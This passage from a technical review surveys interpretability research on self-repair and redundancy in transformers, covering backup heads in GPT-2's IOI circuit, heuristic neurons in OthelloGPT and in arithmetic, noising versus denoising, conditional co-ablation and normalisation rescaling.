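Together, the experiments fit a heuristic ensemble well. The remaining rules can still favour the right answer when one type of rule is missing, but they give it little support when most of the rules for a prompt are gone. The Pythia result also shows that ablating the right neurons for each prompt can make a heuristic ensemble fail almost completely, so a collapse does not necessarily mean that the model uses a single algorithm.

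A weakness of the comparison with random neurons is that the targeted neurons were those that matched their rules best, whereas the control neurons were chosen at random from other rules. If neurons that match a rule closely also tend to have larger effects in general, part of the difference would be unrelated to whether the rule applied. A fairer control would use the best-matching neurons from rules that do not apply.

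Pythia-6.9B is also poor at arithmetic. It got 43% of the prompts right overall and only 4% of the subtractions. Even on the prompts it answered correctly, the right answer may have been only slightly ahead, so a modest loss could have changed the answer. But this can't explain the whole pattern, because the effect was stronger in Llama3-70B, which is far better at arithmetic, than in Pythia-6.9B or GPT-J.

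### Other rules or later compensation

Nikankin and colleagues attribute the partial loss of accuracy in the first experiment to imperfect, overlapping rules, but self-repair could produce the same loss. Suppose the right answer's logit is 1.0 above the next highest. If a rule type contributes 0.6 of that margin and nothing compensates, removing it leaves 0.4. If it contributes 1.2 and later components restore 0.6, the margin is again 0.4. Accuracy would be the same in both cases, although the rule type contributes twice as much in the second.

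The published experiments, including those in the appendices, do not separate these possibilities. Separating them would have required repeating the ablation with the remaining components frozen at their outputs from the intact run. If accuracy had still fallen by 29 points, the other rules would have been enough to explain what survived, while a larger fall would have meant that some of the surviving accuracy came from compensation. The result is hard to predict because some heuristic neurons pass information to later neurons instead of promoting an answer directly. Removing those neurons could make later components perform worse, and freezing the later components would prevent this, which would tend to make the loss smaller.

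The difference between covered and uncovered prompts is less vulnerable to this problem. Suppose removing a rule would cause a loss of 1.0 logit on the prompts it covers and 0.2 on other prompts. If self-repair restores 70% of each loss, the remaining losses are 0.3 and 0.06, so the damage on covered prompts is still five times as large. Self-repair could create such a difference only if it were systematically stronger on uncovered prompts, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

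The damage was uneven across prompts, which is evidence against the possibility that the neurons each help a little with every prompt. The average loss of 29 points could not rule that out by itself. The researchers had assigned neurons to rules before ablating them, and the damage was greater where they would expect from those rules. This shows that different neurons contribute to different prompts, depending on features of the numbers.

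It doesn't show how the network arrives at those features. A neuron that activates for results between 150 and 180 needs some information about the result, which might come from other heuristics or from a single procedure that had already estimated the result. Removing the neuron would damage the same prompts in either case. Small networks trained on modular addition have learned compact mathematical procedures, and a network could in principle run such a procedure and then produce its answer through neurons that each handle a different range.

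### Board patterns in OthelloGPT

Othello makes it easier to check a proposed rule, because the rules of the game are known. OthelloGPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, trained on random sequences of legal moves to predict which moves are legal next. A move is legal if it traps a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and one the player already has.

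Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argued in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that the model tracks the board with many local rules. One rule they found assigns B4, C4 and D4 to a player who has just moved to A4 if B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 already belonged to the other side in a way that prevents a capture, and later layers then have to correct the error.

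They also found neurons in the later layers that detect the patterns making a move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, with 15 to 18 for each square. Among neurons in layers 4 to 6 that promote a single move, they found a near-perfect detector for 75.2% of the patterns. They then ablated the pattern neurons one by one on games containing a matching pattern. In layers 3 to 6, the probability of the associated move changed by an average of −1.5%, compared with 0.03% for the other squares. Each neuron's effect is small, but it is almost entirely limited to the square that the pattern predicts.

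Ablating pattern neurons in the last layer raised the probability of the associated move by an average of 15%. Lin and colleagues suggest that these neurons suppress legal moves because the model learned from random games, in which every legal move is equally likely. Such neurons could also hide damage, since they may have less to suppress when an ablation weakens an earlier neuron's support for a move. The ablations did not test for this.

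*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim more strictly, though not fully independently, since Karvonen and Rager from the original team also worked on it. The researchers fitted each neuron with a decision tree that predicts its activation from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activation. The model still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees' predictions, but performance dropped sharply when they zeroed or mean-ablated the neurons instead.

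For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues then chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They zeroed the neurons that the trees linked to one pattern, and compared positions where only that pattern was present with positions where only the other was. The move was legal in both sets of positions, so a general loss of support for the square would have shown up in both. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the centre of the board:

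| Measure | Targeted pattern present | Other pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the move's logit | 1.854 | 0.682 |
| Fall in the move's probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Cases where probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Cases where probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.76% |
| Fall in legal-move accuracy | 0.16 points | 0.065 points |

The ablation barely changed accuracy because the test counted a prediction as wrong only if an illegal move ranked among the top moves. In one example, the ablation cut a legal move's logit from 8.56 to 4.05, but the illegal moves' logits were about 2.19, so the prediction still counted as correct. Accuracy alone therefore understates how much the neurons matter.

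The contrast ranges from twofold when measured by probability to tenfold under the strictest threshold. The researchers left out the 12 squares nearest the centre because the results there were poor. With all 60 squares included, the difference under the strictest threshold is still clear, at 5.8% against 1.5%.

Singh and colleagues attribute the incomplete effect to other prediction mechanisms they had not found. They did rule out one kind of redundancy, a second linear copy of the board at the end of layer 5. After they removed the directions that encode a square's state there, a new linear classifier trained to recover the state did no better than guessing. The experiment did not freeze later neurons, so those might still have compensated for the missing pattern neurons.

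Lin and colleagues could not rule out that OthelloGPT also learned a compact algorithm, and a reader's comment on their post explains why ruling it out is hard. An ordinary program for finding legal moves repeats the same check at every square. If a network ran all those checks in parallel, each would look like a separate local rule, and ablating one would damage only the moves it covers. The commenter suggests that the list of rules might fairly be called an algorithm if a short description could generate all of it. The ablations show that different neurons handle different patterns, which is compatible with that suggestion.

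### Whether induction heads are repaired

Researchers can interpret the damage from ablating a component more directly if the rest of the model doesn't compensate for its loss. Rushing and Nanda remark anecdotally that induction heads and previous-token heads get no such repair, which, if correct, would make them a useful contrast with the name movers. They suggest that these heads may do work so basic that the model relies on it for every prompt. Later work on induction heads complicates this account.

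*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied a transformer in which many second-layer heads had become strong induction heads. Ablating any one of them, except the strongest, made almost no difference to performance. With only one head left on in that layer, the model performed better when that head had stronger induction behaviour.

The small losses in the first test were probably due to passive redundancy, meaning that the surviving induction heads were already doing enough to keep performance high. The losses do not show that these heads compensated. Heads in the same layer receive the same input and do not receive one another's outputs, so removing one leaves the others unchanged.

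Besides removing the five most inductive heads, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* used the model's weights alone to group heads by how closely the directions one head writes to match those another reads from. One group contained all five induction heads along with others, and ablating it destroyed 94.7% of the copying ability. In six models, deleting a two-dimensional part of the residual stream destroyed between 82% and 96% of the ability. Copying therefore depends on a limited set of heads and directions, but that set extends well beyond the five most inductive heads.

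Gong and colleagues' experiments suggest that other heads can also do more after a group of induction heads is removed, so Rushing and Nanda's remark can't be extended from single heads to groups. None of these later experiments tests the remark about previous-token heads.

Researchers can learn something from which tasks fail after an ablation, even if this doesn't settle the matter. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy meanings. The researchers mean-ablated the token-copying heads in four models, then tested the models on lists of words to translate, capitalise, or match with synonyms or antonyms. In Llama-2-7b, accuracy on synonyms did not change, which fits the idea of a separate route for meanings. In Pythia-6.9b, the same kind of ablation also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. The researchers had no good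 explanation, but suggested that the two routes might be partly fused in Pythia because it had trained on far less text.

The damage in Pythia is easier to interpret than the lack of damage in Llama. If removing a set of heads harms performance on a task, either the task depended on those heads in some way or the ablation disturbed something else the task depended on. If performance doesn't drop, the heads may never have contributed to the task, or other components may have compensated for their removal. Llama-2-7b's accuracy on synonyms was also low to begin with, which left less room for it to fall.

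## The view that redundancy must be removed before damage can be read

When an ablation does no damage, some researchers blame the practice of removing one component at a time. If either of two pathways can produce the answer, removing only one does no damage, so both look unimportant. In their view, researchers have to find the pathways that can replace one another and remove them together before drawing conclusions from the damage.

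Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has several causes and each would have been enough on its own, as when two sparks land on the same dry grass. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that experiments that remove one cause at a time systematically miss such causes. *Skill Path* (2024) makes a similar point about preemption, where testing one cause can hide the effects of others.

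Two of the toy networks described earlier show what joint removal can add. Network B has two copies of a three-step chain. Network C has six rules, and each input needs two of them. Each network has 15 possible pairs of components to remove.

| Network | Components removed | Number of pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Two steps from the same copy | 6 | 100% |
| B | One step from each copy | 9 | 0% |
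| C | Any two rules | 15 | 40% |

B's accuracy averaged over all 15 pairs is also 40%. A researcher who removed pairs at random and reported only the average could not tell the two networks apart. The individual results distinguish them because B either works perfectly or fails completely, while C always fails on the same share of inputs. In a real model, nobody knows in advance which components belong to which pathway.

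### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

After finding the backup heads, Wang and colleagues needed to check whether their circuit for the IOI task left out anything else. They wrote $F(C)$ for the average logit difference when all heads outside circuit $C$ are mean-ablated, and $M$ for the whole model. They then set three criteria.

A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model, so that this gap is small:

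$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

It is complete if the circuit and the model still perform alike after losing the same heads. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, this gap, called the incompleteness score, should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

It is minimal if every head $v$ in the circuit matters in at least one situation. For each $v$ there should be some set $K$ of other heads whose removal makes this change large:

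$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Wang and colleagues explain the criteria with a model that runs two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, in parallel and combines their results with an OR, so either is enough. Suppose the logit difference is 3 if at least one of them is intact and 0 otherwise. $C_1$ alone scores 3, the same as the full model, so it is perfectly faithful. To test its completeness, let $K$ be the whole of $C_1$. Removing $K$ from the circuit leaves nothing, so the circuit scores 0, but the model still has $C_2$ and scores 3. The incompleteness score is the difference, 3, which shows that $C_1$ is an incomplete explanation because it leaves out $C_2$.

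Together, the two circuits are complete and minimal. Removing one step of $C_1$ changes nothing while $C_2$ is intact, so the step looks unnecessary. But if the researcher removes $C_2$ first, removing the same step lowers the score from 3 to 0.

The real circuit passed the faithfulness test reasonably well, with a logit difference within 0.46, or 13%, of the model's 3.56. It also met the minimality criterion, although some heads barely did, with an effect of about 1% of the original logit difference. For most heads, the researchers had to remove other heads of the same type before the effect was clear. For example, removing head 8.10 reduced the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24 after they had removed the other three heads that steer attention away from the repeated name.

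A high minimality score doesn't always mean that a head helps, because the formula ignores the direction of the change. Name mover 9.6 passed the test even though removing it after the other two name movers improved the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

Completeness is much harder to check because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried removing random sets of heads, whole classes of heads such as the name movers, and sets chosen by a greedy search. The search built a set one head at a time, picking from ten randomly drawn candidates at each step to make the incompleteness score as large as possible.

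The random sets and the whole classes gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. One set combined two name movers with two induction heads and a head that attends to the previous token. These high scores showed that the circuit was incomplete, but the researchers could not interpret the sets and so did not know what it lacked.

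They also tested a smaller circuit without the backups and the negative name movers. It was at least as faithful as the full circuit, with a gap of only 0.1, but removing random sets or whole classes was enough to show that it was incomplete. Under the greedy search, both circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores. Adding the backups therefore fixed the failures that simple tests could find, but not the worst ones.

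The figure of 3.09 comes from a greedy search for the worst case, so it is not typical of what happens when heads are removed. The result does show that a researcher can remove several sensible-looking groups of heads, see the expected damage each time, and still have an incomplete account of the model. Wang and colleagues doubt that training would produce perfectly redundant parts. They expect redundancy to be more common when researchers study a narrow task, because two heads that do different jobs across all text may do the same job on one type of sentence.

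### Breaking a working run and repairing a broken one

Researchers can also start from a run in which the behaviour has already failed, which lets them look for redundancy without trying many combinations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares two procedures that both use a clean prompt, on which the model gives the answer of interest, and a corrupted prompt, which differs in a way that changes the answer.

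In noising, or resample ablation, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and replaces one component's output with its output on the corrupted prompt. This shows whether the component is necessary for the answer. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts one component's output from the clean run. If the original answer returns, that output was sufficient to restore it.

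Suppose components A and B both feed a third component, which drives the answer. The results of changing A alone depend on how the third component combines its inputs:

| Procedure | Both A and B needed (AND) | Either A or B enough (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Noising A | The answer is lost, so A is found | B sustains the answer, so A is missed |
| Denoising A | B is still corrupted, so A is missed | The answer returns, so A is found |

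The same holds for B. Noising therefore finds all the parts of an AND structure and misses those of an OR structure, while denoising does the opposite. Heimersheim and Nanda's example of an AND structure is a head that depends on an earlier head, and their example of an OR structure is a set of redundant backup heads.

Successful denoising can make a component look like more of the circuit than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron's clean output brings back "Prize" even though the head is still corrupted, because the neuron computed that output when the head was working. Denoising finds the neuron but misses the head and the word "Peace", both of which the neuron needed.

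Denoising also underestimates backups that are mostly inactive in the clean run, because it can restore only what a head wrote in that run. Gong and colleagues found that the IOI backups roughly tripled their contribution once the name movers were removed, so inserting their clean outputs into a corrupted run would supply only about a third of what they can contribute. Denoising is better suited to pathways that are all fully active in the clean run.

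### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Automated searches for circuits mostly use noising, so they have the same blind spot. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used search called ACDC. It starts at the model's output and works backwards through the edges, which are the connections that carry one component's output to another. It corrupts one edge at a time and permanently removes the edge if the corruption makes little difference.

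When two edges form an OR, ACDC keeps only the one it tests second. Corrupting the first has no effect because the second still works, so ACDC removes the first. Corrupting the second then loses the answer, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit is faithful but shows only one of the two pathways.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, set out to recover both. They describe circuits in terms of three kinds of gate. AND and OR gates work as above, and in an ADDER gate each input adds its own contribution. They built a small example of each from two heads that feed an activation function. Here $x$ is the sum of the heads' outputs, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

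| Gate | Function | Both heads active | First head removed | Second head removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Each head outputs 1, except that the second head in the ADDER gate outputs 1.5.

Methods that learn which edges to keep also recovered only one edge of the OR gate, and their starting values determined which one. A faster method, which estimates each edge's importance from gradients while leaving every other edge intact, recovered neither edge.

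Chen and colleagues address this by running both noising and denoising. They classify an edge as part of an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and an ADDER gate if both do. This roughly doubles the work of a search, whereas testing every combination of edges would quickly become impossible.

They tested the combined method on GPT-2 small with three tasks, including IOI. To measure completeness, they removed the entire circuit from the model and checked how badly the rest performed. This takes one measurement and is much less demanding than Wang and colleagues' criterion. For the same number of edges, removing a circuit found by the combined method did more damage than removing one found by noising alone. The combined circuits also varied less between repeated searches. Among IOI circuits of 1,000 edges found by one of the learning methods, pairs of noising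 circuits differed on about 90 more edges than pairs of combined circuits did.

To check their labels, the researchers removed one or two edges leading to the same component. Removing one AND edge did about as much harm as removing two. Removing one OR edge did little harm, and removing two ADDER edges did much more harm than removing one. The single removals are weak evidence for the labels, since the researchers had put edges in the OR group because noising them had little effect. Comparing single and double removals is more informative.

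Chen and colleagues then looked up what the heads joined by these gates do in the IOI circuit. OR gates almost always combined heads of the same type, such as several induction heads feeding one of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, while AND gates usually combined heads with different functions. One would expect this pattern if the circuit carries out a single procedure whose steps depend on one another and can each be performed by any of several heads.

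Gate types do not show whether a network runs one algorithm or many heuristics, though. The rules in a heuristic ensemble should form ADDER gates, because their contributions to the output are summed. But the three name movers also form an ADDER gate at the model's output, and they all perform the same step of the proposed algorithm.

The proportions of the gates also depend on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while one of the learning methods found far more ADDER edges. If the noising search returns many more edges than the denoising search, some ADDER edges are mislabelled as AND, so Chen and colleagues had both searches return the same number of edges. This makes the labels more consistent but doesn't guarantee that they are right. They acknowledge that their circuits are hardly more faithful than existing ones and describe their contribution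 as mainly theoretical.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues address the narrower problem of finding which other heads become important once a known group of heads that performs a task is removed. Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures the effect of ablating each remaining head both with the known group in place and with it removed.

Let $S$ be the known group, which they call the primary set, and $u$ a head outside it. Let $z_0$ be the logits of the intact model, and let a subscript on $z$ show which heads are ablated. The two effects are:

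$$\delta z_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}} \qquad \delta z_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$$

The score is the increase in the size of the effect:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change $v$ in the logits. For each prompt, it takes the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with every token weighted by its probability $p_i$ in the intact model, and then averages over the prompts:

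$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \text{average of } \sum_i p_i (v_i - \bar{v})^2, \qquad \bar{v} = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so $\mathcal{E}$ is zero. Changes to very unlikely tokens have little effect on $\mathcal{E}$. The calculation doesn't use the right answer, so researchers can apply it to unlabeled prompts.

A head that is equally important before and after the removal scores zero, however important it is. A positive score means the head matters more once the primary set is removed, as one would expect of a backup.

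### Why the intact model can hide a backup

Measuring heads only in the intact model may not be enough, as Gong and colleagues prove with a small example. It has a primary set, a backup head $b$ and an irrelevant head $n$, and its logits are:

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [q + (1 - q)a_b]\,w$$

Here $w$ is a fixed change to the logits, such as one that favours "Mary". The value $q$ is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is removed. The backup's activation $a_b$ is normally 1 and becomes 0 when the backup is ablated. Head $n$ also has an activation of 1, but the formula does not depend on it.

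| Heads ablated | Amount of $w$ in the output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Backup $b$ | 1 |
| Irrelevant head $n$ | 1 |
| Primary set | 1 |
| Primary set and $b$ | 0 |
| Primary set and $n$ | 1 |

While the primary set is present, the bracket equals 1 whatever the backup does, so neither ablating $b$ or $n$ nor slightly changing their activations affects the output. Their activations are also equal, so any score calculated separately for each head from its activation, gradient and ablation effect must give $b$ and $n$ the same value. After the primary set is removed, ablating $b$ removes all of $w$, while ablating $n$ still has no effect. Conditional co-ablation therefore gives $b$ a score of $\mathcal{E}(w)$ and $n$ a score of zero.

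The example proves that a perfectly hidden backup is possible, but real models may not contain one. It also does not rule out methods that use other information from the intact model, such as what a head attends to or how its activity relates to that of other heads.

### Interactions between heads

Gong and colleagues also show what the change in a head's effect consists of. With a single name mover $s$ and a single backup $b$, let $D$ be the loss in logit difference from an ablation. The interaction between the heads is the part of the joint loss that their separate losses do not account for:

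$$I_{s,b} = D(s,b) - D(s) - D(b)$$

The loss from ablating $b$ after $s$ has gone is:

$$D(s,b) - D(s) = D(b) + I_{s,b}$$

Suppose ablating the name mover alone lowers performance by 0.2, ablating the backup alone has no effect, and ablating both lowers performance by 1.5. The interaction is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0 = 1.3. With the name mover gone, ablating the backup lowers performance by a further 1.3, so the whole increase in the backup's effect comes from the interaction.

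With three name movers, the backup can interact with each one, each pair, and all three together, which makes seven interactions. The change in the backup's effect is exactly the sum of these interactions, and conditional co-ablation measures that sum without computing the separate terms. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, this takes 283 evaluations, compared with 567 for a version that measures only the interactions with single name movers. However, interactions with opposite signs can cancel, so a low score does not prove that there are no interactions.

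The method also misses passive redundancy, as in network B. Ablating the second copy does the same damage whether or not the first is present, so the interaction is zero and the second copy scores zero as a backup.

The IOI heads are different. Gong and colleagues compared the losses from ablating heads one at a time with the loss from ablating them together, starting from a logit difference of 2.57:

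| Heads ablated | Sum of separate losses | Loss when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven heads together caused 1.9 times the sum of their separate losses, while for random sets of the same size the joint loss was roughly equal to the sum. If the name movers and the backups are treated as two units, their interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, so more than half of the joint loss appears only when both groups are missing.

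Even this joint ablation did not make the model fail. About half of the original logit difference remained, and the model still chose the right name on 71% of the prompts. Other heads may have already been supporting the answer, or additional heads may have started to compensate. A researcher who wants to remove all redundancy before reading the damage has no clear sign of when to stop, and any network will fail if enough of it is removed.

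### How well the method finds the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether their score could pick out the eight known backup heads from the 141 heads left after setting aside the name movers. They measured success by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head.

Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. Pairing each of the eight backups with each of the 133 other heads gives 1,064 pairs, and the method ranked about 1,000 of them correctly. The best of the standard methods that score each head in the intact model reached 0.665, and single ablation reached 0.603. Measuring each head's effect only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, lower than conditional co-ablation because that ranking also favours heads that were already important before the removal.

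The result depended on removing the right heads, since other groups of three that did similar damage averaged only 0.40. Holding the model's internal rescaling factors at their values in the intact model raised the score for the true name movers to 0.983, so the method was not just detecting the rescaling that follows an ablation.

When few of the candidates are backups, a method can have a high ROC-AUC and still rank many non-backups near the top. Only four of the eight known backups were among the method's top eight heads, so a researcher who treated those eight as a finished list would miss the other four. About six were in the top 20. Some of the other highly ranked heads may be real backups that Wang and colleagues did not label.

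The gap between 0.941 and 0.665 also overstates how well the backups are hidden in the intact model. Gong and colleagues found that, with nothing removed, ranking heads by how closely their activity followed the name movers' gave 0.93. Ranking them by their attention to the right name gave 0.96, but this requires the researcher to know already what a name mover does. The real backups are evidently less well hidden than the one in the proof.

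The test also favours conditional methods, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built another reference set using only the intact model, choosing heads that attended to the right name and could copy it but contributed little to the answer. Three of the five heads they found were already known backups. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this set, compared with 0.444 for single ablation, so its success does not depend only on how the original labels were made.

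### Adding the backups to the circuit

Finding backups should also make an explanation of the model more complete. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from both the whole model and a circuit, then compared the two losses. The gap was 0.47 for a circuit without the backups. Adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation reduced it to 0.24, while adding random heads gave a gap of about 0.50. The circuit from the earlier work had a gap of 0.30.

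This test is much easier than the one the original circuit failed. It removes only one group of heads, the name movers, whereas Wang and colleagues' criterion covers every set of heads in the circuit. The drop to 0.24 therefore does not mean that the circuit would now survive a greedy search.

A small gap also doesn't guarantee that the right heads have been found. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal, regardless of their earlier importance, reduced the gap further, to 0.18, although only one of them was a known backup. The researchers therefore also ablated each selection together with the name movers and compared the resulting logit differences with those produced by ablating the known backups. The average distance was 0.99 for the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation, 1.71 for the heads with the largest effects, and 1.24 for random selections. Conditional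 co-ablation therefore did only somewhat better than chance on this measure.

### What the researcher must already know

Conditional co-ablation can only find backups for heads that the researcher has already identified. A partial list is enough in the IOI task, where supplying a single name mover still gave a ROC-AUC of 0.94. Wrong entries lower the score more than missing ones. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers reduced it to 0.92, and adding four reduced it to 0.74.

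For an unfamiliar behaviour, making the first list of main heads may be the hardest part, because self-repair can hide them from single ablations. Wang and colleagues found the name movers through their direct effects, but this method would help less with heads that mainly pass information on. Gong and colleagues could check their results against documented backups only in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit.

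Even a correct list of backups does not show whether they run the same algorithm as the heads they replace, because the score measures only how much more a head affects the logits. A backup might copy the one name that has not been repeated, as a name mover does, or it might follow a cruder rule, such as copying the first name in the sentence, that happens to give the right answer on many prompts. Either kind of head could affect the logits more once the name movers are removed.

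## The view that apparent repair is a side effect of ablation or of wiring already active

Much apparent repair has explanations that don't require another part of the network to be able to do the ablated component's job. A later component may already have been cancelling part of the ablated component's signal before the ablation, so that less of the signal reached the output than its direct effect suggests. The final normalisation step may also magnify the signals that remain after the ablation. In either case, the damage can be small even if the network has no second copy of a procedure and no overlapping rules.

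### Erasure and self-repair in a toy model

McGrath and colleagues use a toy equation, $y = x + f(x,u)$, to separate cancellation from true self-repair. Normally $x$ equals the input $u$, and ablation sets $x$ to zero. In self-repair, $f$ supplies the missing $u$, so the output stays the same. The output also stays the same in what they call erasure, where $f = -x$ and so cancels whatever $x$ contributes.

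Rushing and Nanda describe a partial version, in which an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one subtracts $0.7x$. If $u = 1$, the three cases are:

| Case | Output when intact | Output after ablating $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Erasure | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Partial erasure | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

In every row, $x$ has a direct effect of 1. The usual calculation compares this with the change in the output and gives self-repair scores of 1, 1 and 0.7, but something takes over from $x$ only in the first row. With partial erasure, the ablation removes everything that $x$ was delivering to the output, and the score of 0.7 arises entirely because a subtraction has stopped.

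If a backup takes over when a component is ablated, the total effect understates what that component does in the intact model. If a later component was instead erasing the ablated component's signal, the direct effect overstates how much of that signal the model used, and there is no hidden pathway to find.

Erasure produces apparent repair only if the later component responds to the earlier one. If a component further upstream instead drives both the earlier component's addition and the later one's subtraction, ablating the addition leaves the subtraction in place, and the logit falls by the full direct effect.

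### Rescaling in the final normalisation

Before a transformer converts the residual stream to logits, it divides the stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. LayerNorm and a simpler variant, RMSNorm, both do this. Interpretability researchers often treat $S$ as a constant, but an ablation can change it. For a head whose output goes straight to the final normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the correct token's logit:

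$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, and $\text{logit}$ is the original logit. Suppose this logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation shortens the stream so that $S/S' = 1.02$. If the replacement output has no direct effect, the first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no later head or neuron has changed its output. At a ratio of 1.05, it would fall by only about 0.03.

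Rushing and Nanda suggest that the stream usually gets shorter because, when a head strongly predicts the correct token, other components probably do too, so the head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing that output shortens the stream, and replacing it with an output from unrelated text is unlikely to lengthen it again. They tested a last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. Resample ablation gave the expected ratio above 1 about 91% of the time.

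Rescaling restores much less of the correct token's lead over a close rival, because it magnifies the rival's logit as well. Suppose the rival in the example has a logit of 8 and the head does not affect it. The lead is 2 before the ablation. The ablation would cut it to 9.5 − 8 = 1.5 without rescaling, and cuts it to 1.02 × 1.5 = 1.53 with rescaling. Rescaling therefore raises the correct token's logit by 0.19 but its lead by only 0.03.

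To estimate how much rescaling contributes in practice, Rushing and Nanda split each head's self-repair into three parts:

$$\text{self-repair} = \sum_{\text{later heads}} \Delta DE + \sum_{\text{later MLPs}} \Delta DE + \Delta DE_{\text{LayerNorm}}$$

They measured the first two and attributed the remainder to rescaling. On the tokens where each head contributed most, the remainder averaged around 30% of the head's direct effect in many layers. They present this as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise figure, because they again limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. An average of 30% could mean that rescaling restores about a third of the direct effect on a typical token, or that it restores the whole effect on 30% of tokens and none on the others.

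In places, the paper also calls the 30% a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the example above, rescaling restores 38% of the direct effect but accounts for all of the repair.

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models repair themselves intentionally. They later came to see the rescaling as a side effect of the model's arithmetic. They warn that other cases of repair may also be side effects, because an ablation can produce internal states that no real input would produce.

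However, rescaling can't explain the IOI backups. When Gong and colleagues held the scaling factors at their values from the intact model, the known backups kept about 80% of the growth in their ablation effects, while the average growth for other heads fell below zero.

### Anti-erasure neurons and copy suppression

McGrath and colleagues had found erasure in whole MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible by ablating a head in Pythia-160M just before the final MLP layer. For each of the 2% of tokens on which that layer compensated most, they picked out the neuron that compensated most. This neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation, a change Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the logit, so measuring only its total effect would have missed the erasure.

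A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, whose final MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the most compensating neuron made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that compensate most vary from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens.

The researchers' method of picking these neurons probably exaggerates the pattern. In a layer with thousands of neurons, some will shift in the helpful direction by chance, and choosing those with the largest increase favours neurons that started low. Rushing and Nanda also estimate that around 40% of the layer's neurons change a little after an ablation, in ways that largely cancel out, so anti-erasure is only part of what the layer does.

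Attention heads can behave in a similar way. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, which the IOI researchers had called a negative name mover. According to Ahmad and colleagues' summary, the head suppresses the token the model is currently predicting. In the IOI task, the name movers raise the logit of "Mary" and head 10.7 then lowers it. Ablating the name movers leaves the head less to suppress, so some of the lost support for "Mary" appears to come back.

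This explains part of the backup behaviour in the IOI task without assuming any spare name mover, but not all of it, because the backups' combined support for the right name also grew.

### A graded intervention in place of deletion

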